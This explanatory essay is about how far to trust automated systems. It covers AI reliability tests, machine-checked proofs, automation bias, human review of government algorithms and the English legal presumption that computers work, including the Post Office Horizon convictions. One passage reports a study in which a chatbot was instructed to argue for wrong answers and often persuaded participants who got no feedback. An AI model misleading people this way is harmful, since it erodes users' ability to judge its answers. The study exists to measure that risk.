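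Answers also vary between runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters on easy questions. Their test has 544 prompts, in families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic or following an instruction about format. To build the families, the researchers wrote questions that people find easy and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

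They then tested 18 models. The best five gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they solved every family when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

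Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four unrelated questions will get all four right only 89% of the time. The scores also don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already got wrong. But the consistent score is closer to what an organisation needs to know before it stops checking. If a model reads photographed payslips for the agency and gets 97% of them right, a claimant who sends in twelve a year has about a 31% chance of at least one misreading. Photographs may be a particularly bad place to stop checking, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

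Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that the leading models fail. A search like this can prove that a fault exists but can't show how common it is. The agency therefore also needs random sampling, which measures how often failures occur but will probably miss the rare ones if used alone.

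It might also have several models read each payslip and accept the reading only if they agree. That would probably catch many mistakes, but the experiment with 27 programs is a reason not to multiply the models' error rates together. Models from different companies failed the coffee-mug question, so what is hard for one may be hard for the others.

### What a machine-checked proof supports

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every permitted input. In formal verification, a person or an AI writes a mathematical specification of what the program should do, then proves that a formal description of the program satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing these proofs is an ideal job for language models. It doesn't matter if they make things up, because the checker rejects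 any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Verification used to take too much expert labour for most software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any. It later took experts years to prove that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in work with the company Theorem, the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

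Those libraries already had automated tests that feed a program unusual inputs to try to make it crash. An automatic process turned the tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to a set size could cause a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. Testing could not have supported the same conclusion, because even a file of a few kilobytes has too many possible contents to try them all.

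According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which tests feed data into the libraries. They show that, on inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that meets this standard could still return the wrong answer. The proofs also assume that a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system is accurate.

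The agency could ask for a stronger proof, that its software follows the written matching rule. Suppose the rule is to flag an overpayment whenever an employer reports higher wages for a month than the claimant declared. Claude might prove that the program follows this rule for every possible pair of figures. Ruth's flag would still be wrong, because her employer reported five weeks' pay and she declared four. The proof would help in her dispute by ruling out a programming error, so that she and the agency could focus on the rule and the wage data. But it would justify presuming only that the program applied the rule, and the agency would need other evidence to presume that Ruth was overpaid.

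Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how a specification can go wrong unnoticed. Researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45) and had it translate the claim into formal language. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, the computer accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant what they were supposed to mean. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in recommending expert review, but their examples support the recommendation.

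Some of the remaining gaps can be narrowed. A proof about source code may not hold for the code the machine runs, because the compiler that translates it can have bugs. The Anthropic proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code, as is a proof for an ordinary Linux program that Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Better records would also help. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. If none of the 239 results failed over several years of use, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.3%, although results that share a processor model and a method are hardly independent trials.

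Proof helps less directly with learned systems, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of reading a payslip correctly. The agency could still verify the ordinary software around the model. It might prove, for instance, that the software can never deduct more than £50 a month without an official's prior approval, whether or not the model reads the payslip correctly. The model would still make mistakes, but the agency would have good grounds for trusting that limit.

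## Do people trust or distrust machines when left to themselves?

A rule that an official must approve large deductions protects Ruth only if the official would refuse a wrong one. If officials tend to approve whatever the software proposes, a formal presumption that it is correct strengthens that tendency. If they tend to ignore the software, the same presumption might correct a harmful habit. Psychologists have found both tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite other available evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it outperforms people, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

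### Following a machine against the evidence

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's NASA report on the work, describes how 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

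The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. An agency therefore can't rule out automation bias by asking its staff whether they trust the software. It may be better to ask whether they still see checking as their job, since students who said the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more mistakes.

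Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the rest. The aid would therefore have done more harm than good only if the mistakes it caused were nearly twice as serious as the ones it prevented. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless took the results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

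### Avoiding a machine that has made mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports what looks like the opposite habit in five studies with about 2,400 participants. People forecast how well business students had done on their course, or how American states ranked for airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's (in most of the studies, their own). People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

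Participants who saw the model's results before choosing were less likely to pick it than those who had not. In most of the studies, this was true even of people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

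Unrealistic expectations may explain part of this. In one study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. People who had seen the results still expected about 15, so disappointment is probably not the full explanation.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured trust by how far people move towards advice:

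weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. In an experiment with 202 people, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and then revised their guesses. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when the same advice was attributed to other people. For example, someone who guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move 45% of the way by settling on 152. People also relied more on algorithmic advice when forecasting the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer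 human advice.

"Appreciation" slightly overstates this, because people can prefer a machine's advice to a stranger's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm averaged the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt its answer outright, but they gave it a weight of only 34%.

### Why the results differ

Whether people had seen the machine fail explains most of the apparent conflict. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results. Given the choice, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who hadn't seen the model's results didn't avoid it either. People seem to start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and to turn against it when they see it make mistakes.

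With language models, people may not notice the mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for either the right answers or the wrong ones. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%.

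A benefit office gives its staff very little feedback of this kind. Suppose officials accept all 5,900 flags in the earlier example, of which 4,950 are wrong, and one in ten of the wrongly flagged claimants wins a challenge. The officials see 495 reversals. If they assume the remaining flags are correct, they will think the software is right 92% of the time, when the true figure is 16%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. In Ruth's case, approving the flag might take one click, while rejecting it means finding her payslips.

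Expertise makes people harder to sway, which can make their judgments better or worse. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with members of the public on forecasts that included Brexit. The professionals gave less weight to all advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the public on an identification task. Cadets switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

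The kind of task has a less consistent effect. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that people are reluctant to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective, which is hard to reconcile with the result on romantic attraction. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings, and that many kept their preference after learning more about the algorithm.

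People may also forget that they can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, and with no money at stake they declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose with AI advice from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

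The fall in accuracy reflects the choice of questions, so it doesn't show how AI advice affects people in general. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for a benefit agency, because a confident message on the screen may discourage officials from investigating doubtful flags.

### Pressure from targets and blame

Employers can add to the pressure to accept a machine's output. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that organisations which introduce decision software expect staff to decide faster and handle more cases, while still holding them responsible for the results. Suppose an official has eight hours to clear 60 flags, a proper check takes 20 minutes, and an approval without a check takes one. She can check at most 22 and has to approve the other 38 unread, however sceptical she is.

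Rewarding accuracy makes people rely on AI slightly less. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for a right answer and took ten cents for a wrong one. People then consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy with AI available rose from 10% to 17%. People with the same incentives but no AI reached 33%.

The risk of blame can give an official good reason to approve a computer's fraud flag when in doubt. If she rejects the flag, she is personally responsible for the decision, and her manager can ask why she overruled the computer if the claimant turns out to be a fraudster. If she approves a wrong flag, she has followed the usual procedure, and most such mistakes never come to light.

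But people who follow the machine can still be blamed when it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, even though he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department disciplined two of them. The officers had investigated badly, but they hadn't chosen to buy such an unreliable system.

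People may also think less of professionals who consult a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human, and Dietvorst and Bartels cite a finding that patients prefer doctors who don't consult one. A doctor who expects patients to think this way has a reason to ignore good advice from an algorithm. However, these are attitudes to doctors in general, and jurors could well judge a doctor differently if they know that a patient came to harm after the doctor rejected a correct warning.

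Telling people they are accountable may not be enough to make them check a machine's work. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel responsible.

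### Does human review work?

Many governments rely on human review to make automated decisions acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that the evidence contradicts this.

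Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from the advice of risk-assessment software, they often do so to detain people it recommended releasing. A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that people overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Participants would have been at least 11 percentage points more accurate if they had never overridden the advice. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the advice, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

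Reviewers can also apply their discretion unequally. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following algorithmic advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Green cites related studies in which American judges treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. An official might likewise approve a flag on a claimant with a foreign name but check the file of a flagged claimant who reminds her of a neighbour. The overall override rate could still look acceptable, so the agency would have to compare rates between groups to detect the disparity.

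Green thinks overseeing an algorithm is inherently difficult. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. He also argues that requiring review can make matters worse by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose the system to the frontline workers who operate it.

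Whether review makes matters worse depends on what the agency would do without it. Suppose officials review all 5,900 flags at £100 each and approve wrong ones as often as Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, about 65% of the time. Even if they never reject a correct flag, about 3,230 wrongful collections go ahead, and the total cost is about £7.1 million. That is less than the £9.9 million cost of accepting every flag unread, so weak review helps if the agency would otherwise have collected automatically. But it is more than seven times the £950,000 cost of ignoring every flag, so if the agency would not have acted on the flags without a promise of human review, that promise has caused over £6 million of harm.

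Green's evidence is therefore a strong argument against using human review to justify bad software, but a weaker one against review itself. He proposes requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of review works, and then to submit both for public approval. He doesn't want governments to let the algorithms run without review. Later sections cover the legal duties to provide human review and the position of pilots and others who must overrule a machine within seconds.

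### Designing better review

Critics could reply to Green that most agencies have designed review badly. He partly agrees and accepts that better design would probably help somewhat, but he doubts that it can solve the whole problem.

One of the better-supported changes is to have people reach their own decision before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and Green also calls it promising. In Ruth's case, the official would have to calculate her March payment from the payslips without knowing the software's conclusion. An official who receives only flagged files already knows that conclusion, so the agency would need to mix in some files that the software had cleared. That costs money and removes much of the time saving expected from the software. Deciding first may also leave people too attached to their first answer. The West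 Point participants made their own identification first and mostly erred by rejecting good advice. The agency might accept officials rejecting more correct flags in exchange for less over-reliance, because it considers a wrongful collection twice as harmful as a missed fraud.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance on a machine, but that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A message that Ruth has an 87% risk score gives an official nothing to check. If the message instead says that her employer reported £1,450 for five weeks and she declared £1,160 for four, the official can see within seconds that both figures come to £290 a week.

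Adding warnings or staff does not always reduce mistakes. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Neither a second person nor the word "verify" added to each instruction changed the number of mistakes. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Agencies should therefore be cautious about assuming that requiring a second signature will reduce errors.

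Officials also need real power to override an algorithm. Green reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by an algorithm that scores the risk to children. This is probably the best evidence from practice that review can work. Having some control may also make people less inclined to abandon a useful tool. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This preference for some control doesn't show that people use it well.

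Paperwork can undo this power to override the software. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also puts the burden of proof on officials who disagree with the software, since those who approve its decisions don't have to write anything. Asking for a one-line reason for both approvals and overrides would be fairer.

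Audits that cover only overrides also miss the wrong flags that officials approved. The agency could instead audit a random sample of all decisions, and slip some files that it knows the software has flagged wrongly into officials' caseloads. If officials caught all of 30 such files, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10%. If they approved 20 of the 30, the agency would know, before telling Ruth that an official had looked at her case, that its human review was mostly a formality.

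## Why do English courts presume that computers work?

A benefit agency can decide for itself how far to trust its software. If it prosecutes Ruth for fraud, however, the court must follow the legal rules on computer evidence, and England and Wales have used both defaults. Until 2000, a criminal court could not accept a computer record as evidence unless somebody showed that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was, unless there is evidence that it may not have been.

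### Section 69

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on a computer document to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. A prosecutor had to prove both points beyond reasonable doubt, usually with a signed certificate from somebody who knew the computer.

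Courts varied in how much proof they required that a computer was working. In *Shephard* (1992), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted shop till rolls on the testimony of a store detective. Lord Griffiths thought that an expert would very rarely be necessary, because a witness who knew what the computer was supposed to do could say that it was doing it. The Law Commission's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995) describes a stricter decision, *Cochrane*, about withdrawals from a cash machine. The machine checked each customer's number against a bank's mainframe. The appeal court overturned the conviction because the prosecution had given no evidence that the mainframe was working.

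### The Law Commission's reasons

The Law Commission, a public body that recommends changes to the law, proposed in a 1995 consultation paper that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It confirmed the recommendation in 1997. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69*, looked again at the experts the Commission had cited and found that several disagreed with the Commission.

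One of the Commission's reasons was that section 69 did not address the main causes of computer error. The Commission quoted Colin Tapper, a leading academic on computers and law, who had written that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from somebody entering wrong data. Even if that is true, hidden software faults can make up a larger share of the errors that reach a court, because staff have already corrected the obvious ones. For example, if a system makes 1,000 errors, staff might correct 900 immediately, leaving 80 wrong entries and 20 hidden software faults. Tapper's description would fit 98% of all the errors, but software would be to blame for a fifth of those left to cause a dispute. Wrong entries also make a record less reliable as evidence against the accused. A shopkeeper who types £2,000 instead of £200 creates a shortfall without stealing anything.

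Christie found that Tapper had made the remark while complaining that the rule for civil cases was too lax. Under that rule, courts could admit computer records without checking whether the person who supplied the information could have known it was true. The Commission used Tapper's complaint to support a more relaxed rule for criminal cases.

The Commission's argument about the time needed to satisfy section 69 was better. In a five-week trial at Isleworth Crown Court in 1995, the prosecution's evidence came from computers linked to others in four English towns or cities and one in Oklahoma. The court spent 15 to 20 hours satisfying the section. The Commission expected this problem to get worse as networks spread, and it doubted that the certificates were worth much. It quoted Alistair Kelman and Richard Sizer's *The Computer in Court* (1982), which pointed out that the manager of a large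 system may not know enough about it to swear that it was working properly.

That is a good reason to doubt the certificate. But if a system is too complicated for its own manager to vouch for, a court that presumes it was working is also guessing. Kelman and Sizer wanted managers to provide more information, in a seven-part statement covering topics such as testing, software updates and security. Stephen Castell, whom the Commission also quoted on the difficulty of certifying computers, wanted stronger safeguards too. The Commission was entitled to agree with them about the problem but reject their solution, but it should have explained why it did so.

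The Commission also pointed out that the person who wants to use a computer document may have no access to the computer. A customer with a bank's printout can't prove that the bank's system was working, although the bank could, so section 69 put the burden on the wrong party. But when the owner of a computer uses its records against somebody else, section 69 already put the burden on the right party, and repeal would move it to the other party. Tapper had made this point about civil cases too, and in the same article he called the result in criminal cases "satisfactory".

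The Commission recognised the danger to defendants. It answered that the defence could ask the court to order disclosure, and that a judge could exclude evidence that would be unfair to admit. It added in its 1997 report that very little evidence might be enough to rebut the presumption if the defendant could not be expected to produce more (quoted in Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). It was satisfied that nobody would be convicted merely for failing to produce evidence they could not obtain. A low threshold for rebuttal would have been a sensible safeguard, but Parliament did not write it into law when it passed the repeal.

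Another complaint was that an expert could base an opinion on a printout that had not passed the section 69 test, even though the court could not admit the printout. Parliament could have removed that inconsistency just as well by making experts check their printouts. A further complaint was that a court had rejected a breath-alcohol reading because the machine's clock was wrong, although the clock had no effect on the reading. The House of Lords corrected that interpretation of section 69 in *McKeown* (1997), without repeal.

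The Commission also worried that defence lawyers could raise a "smoke-screen" by questioning witnesses about the fallibility of computers in general. This was a reasonable concern, since a jury can infer very little about one record from the fact that all software has bugs. But a defendant needs specific information to cast doubt on a particular record, and the system's operator usually has it.

Finally, the Commission knew of no problems in places without a special rule, such as Scotland, New Zealand and the United States. That is weak evidence, because wrong records that nobody detects go unreported. Some American courts had also demanded more openness in return. In a 1970 case that Tapper discussed, an appeal court told prosecutors to let the defence examine the program before trial.

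### Repeal

The Post Office, which supported repeal, provided the strongest illustration of the access problem. It brought its own prosecutions, including against sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract. In July 1995 the Post Office (1995) told the Commission that section 69 was too strict and could hamper prosecutions. It explained in October that many sub-postmasters now kept their accounts on a computer that nobody else used. If it prosecuted one of them for theft, the defendant might be the only person able to give the evidence that section 69 required. This was a real difficulty for a prosecutor, and it also meant that only the accused could say whether the computer in such a branch was working.

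On 26 July 1999, Lord Williams of Mostyn told the House of Lords that section 69 had become hard for both prosecution and defence to satisfy, and that it burdened businesses that had to supply certificates and witnesses. Hansard (1999), the official record of debates, records no other speech on the change before the House agreed to it.

An older rule then applied. Courts presume, in the words of the evidence textbook *Phipson*, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. They had applied this rule to speedometers, traffic lights and breath-testing machines. Another textbook, *Cross*, limited the presumption to instruments commonly known to be in working order more often than not. In *Castle v Cross* (1984), a breath-test case, the judges approved *Phipson*'s version, which has no such limit. A court could therefore presume that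 a machine was working without first asking how reliable machines of that kind were.

The Commission saw no reason to exclude computers from the rule, and *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020) reports that courts have applied it to them since the repeal. But software errors are often invisible, whereas anyone at a junction can see that a traffic light is stuck on red. The presumption also would not settle a case like Ruth's, in which the computer works but its matching rule is at fault.

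### How the rule worked against sub-postmasters

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a networked accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon recorded a branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock it should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference and sometimes prosecuted them.

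The prosecution still had to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant had been dishonest. The presumption meant only that it did not have to prove Horizon had been working when it produced the figures. But a jury that accepted that the figures were right and the cash was missing could easily conclude that the sub-postmaster had taken it.

To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed some evidence that Horizon might not have been working. The party relying on the computer must then prove that it was working, according to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, which repealed section 69. The defendant therefore had only a burden of production, like Jim when he looked for another weather forecast, while the burden of persuasion stayed with the prosecution.

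In practice, defendants had very little evidence to produce. One Horizon fault, the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug, made branch accounts appear to balance to staff while the central system recorded a discrepancy. Christie notes that users could not have detected it. Fujitsu held the error logs that might have revealed such faults. Defendants could ask the prosecution for them, but Elkington (2024), in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, points out that courts do not allow "fishing expeditions", so it helped to know which documents existed. Many defendants could not get enough legal aid to pay for an expert. Sub-postmasters saw the figures for one branch, while the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare thousands. Some defendants also believed it when they were told that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

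Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting, because they had signed accounts that did not match the cash in the branch. No jury considered Horizon's reliability in those cases.

### Seema Misra

Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where an audit in January 2008 found a shortfall of about £74,000. At her trial in 2010 she denied theft and blamed Horizon, with the support of a computer expert. Her lawyers asked for more of the system's data. The Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer to defend the system, and the jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

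Shortly before the trial, staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed the mismatch bug, but nobody told the defence. The bug affected a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra used, so it did not explain her shortfall. But it showed that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong without the sub-postmaster knowing, which is the sort of evidence a defendant needs to rebut the presumption.

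Misra's conviction stood until April 2021, when the Court of Appeal decided *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). The judges considered the cases of 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. They quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, ruling that a fair trial had been impossible and that prosecuting these people at all was an affront to the public conscience. Cornerstone Barristers' *Court of Appeal Overturns 39 Convictions* explains that the Post Office had a duty to investigate claims that Horizon was faulty. The Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by assuming that the defendants were guilty unless they could prove otherwise.

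### What the civil case revealed

The appeals succeeded largely because of a civil case. Alan Bates and several hundred other claimants sued the Post Office and obtained evidence about Horizon that criminal defendants had not seen. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon had been "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, as Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports. He thought it slightly more robust in the following years and more robust still from 2017.

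He also found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and that people with remote access could change branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. These findings showed that a Horizon shortfall alone was poor evidence of theft, though they did not establish what had happened in every branch.

Counts of those affected vary. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Elkington says that over 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015, probably including some prosecuted by other bodies. By June 2022, appeal courts had quashed more than 70 convictions, according to Bohm and colleagues. Parliament then quashed most of the rest together in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, without requiring anyone to appeal, which brought the total quashed into the hundreds.

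### Was the presumption to blame?

Bohm and colleagues hold that the presumption caused widespread injustice because defendants had no way to rebut it. In *Computer says guilty*, David Allen Green (2023) thinks the prosecutions might well have gone differently if section 69 had still been in force.

Elkington disagrees. After *Shephard* and *McKeown*, she argues, the Post Office could have satisfied section 69 by showing that the Horizon terminals were working, which would not have revealed hidden bugs. She blames the failure to disclose evidence. If the Post Office had handed over what it and Fujitsu knew, defendants could have rebutted the presumption. If it was determined to conceal the faults, a certificate might not have stopped it.

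The presumption's effect is hard to trace in trial records. The prosecutor has no need to mention it if the defence does not challenge the computer, and the question doesn't arise if the defendant pleads guilty. If a trial record doesn't mention the presumption, it could have decided the case or made no difference.

Elkington probably underrates section 69. The Isleworth court spent those hours on it more than two years after *Shephard*, and the Post Office is unlikely to have complained about a formality. Christie also recounts the case of John Munden, a policeman who told his bank that money was missing from his account. A court convicted him of attempted deception in 1994, but the case collapsed on appeal when the bank would not supply evidence for its claims about its computers. The security researcher Ross Anderson thought many victories of this kind had depended on section 69.

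But Elkington's explanation fits Misra's case better. Misra challenged Horizon, and the prosecution produced a witness to defend it, much as section 69 would have required. She lost because the jury did not hear about known faults. The presumption probably did more harm to people who had no expert, or who pleaded guilty because they saw no way to fight. A defendant had to find something wrong with Horizon's figures to keep them out of evidence, whereas section 69 would have required the prosecutor to offer evidence about Horizon before using them. The presumption therefore also gave the Post Office more to gain by keeping quiet about faults.

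### Capture

The cases involving Capture, an accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s before Horizon, help test this argument because section 69 was still in force. If those convictions were wrong, a rule of default distrust did not prevent them. For instance, a sub-postmaster who admitted signing false accounts could have given the prosecution most of what it needed.

The 2024 Act covers only Horizon, so people convicted on Capture's figures still have to appeal. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders (June 2026) reported that the Post Office was objecting to a Capture appeal, even though an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

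### The call for evidence

In May 2022, a justice minister told Parliament that the presumption applied widely and could be rebutted, and that the government had no plans to review it. The government changed its position after the scandal drew much more public attention. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views by 15 April.

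The ministry asked whether the presumption was fit for modern prosecutions, how easy it was to rebut and what made rebuttal difficult. It also asked for examples from other countries and from other situations in which somebody must certify software. Anyone proposing a replacement had to consider whether it would be practical and suit future technology, and whether there were enough qualified experts to make it work.

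The ministry also asked which evidence a new rule should cover, and proposed including evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, the results of automated fraud detection and the output of AI systems. The rule would exclude evidence that a device captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, video and breathalyser readings. A wider rule could require proof that computers worked properly in a great many cases, because digital material is now common in prosecutions for fraud and sexual offences.

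This boundary is hard to draw. Elkington points out that software can fill in missing parts of a CCTV image, so a video may contain details that the camera never recorded. A breathalyser is an odd example of a device that only records, because it calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal, much as Horizon calculated a balance from transactions. A better reason to treat the two differently is that an examiner can test a breathalyser on a sample of known alcohol content, as with a gas meter, whereas a sub-postmaster had no independent record of what the Horizon balance should have been.

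## What could replace the presumption in court?

Horizon showed how badly a presumption can work when only the computer's owner has the evidence that would rebut it. Members of the House of Lords and a committee of American judges and lawyers have drafted other rules for machine evidence. Their proposals differ in what makes a court examine a machine's reliability, who then has to prove what, and which machines are exempt.

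Suppose a camera films a man stealing from a shop. A police officer runs the image through facial-recognition software, which searches 500,000 photographs and matches it to a man named Daniel. The officer can use the software but doesn't know how it works. The software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, so a search of this size produces five wrong matches on average. Even if the thief's photograph is in the database and the software finds it, only about one match in six is right. The prosecutor wants to use the match as evidence.

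Under the present English presumption, Daniel would need some evidence that the software may not have been working. He is unlikely to find any, because the software worked as designed. His lawyer could still tell the jury how often such searches pick out the wrong person, if she could get the figure. Rules outside the presumption, such as those on expert evidence, might also help him.

### Restoring section 69

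In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69, the old rule requiring proof that a computer had been working. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, she argues that a lone defendant cannot look inside a large company's system, and that AI makes it even riskier to presume that computer evidence is reliable. According to her explanatory note, prosecutors would have to offer a "reasonable demonstration" of reliability, which sounds milder than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that the old section required.

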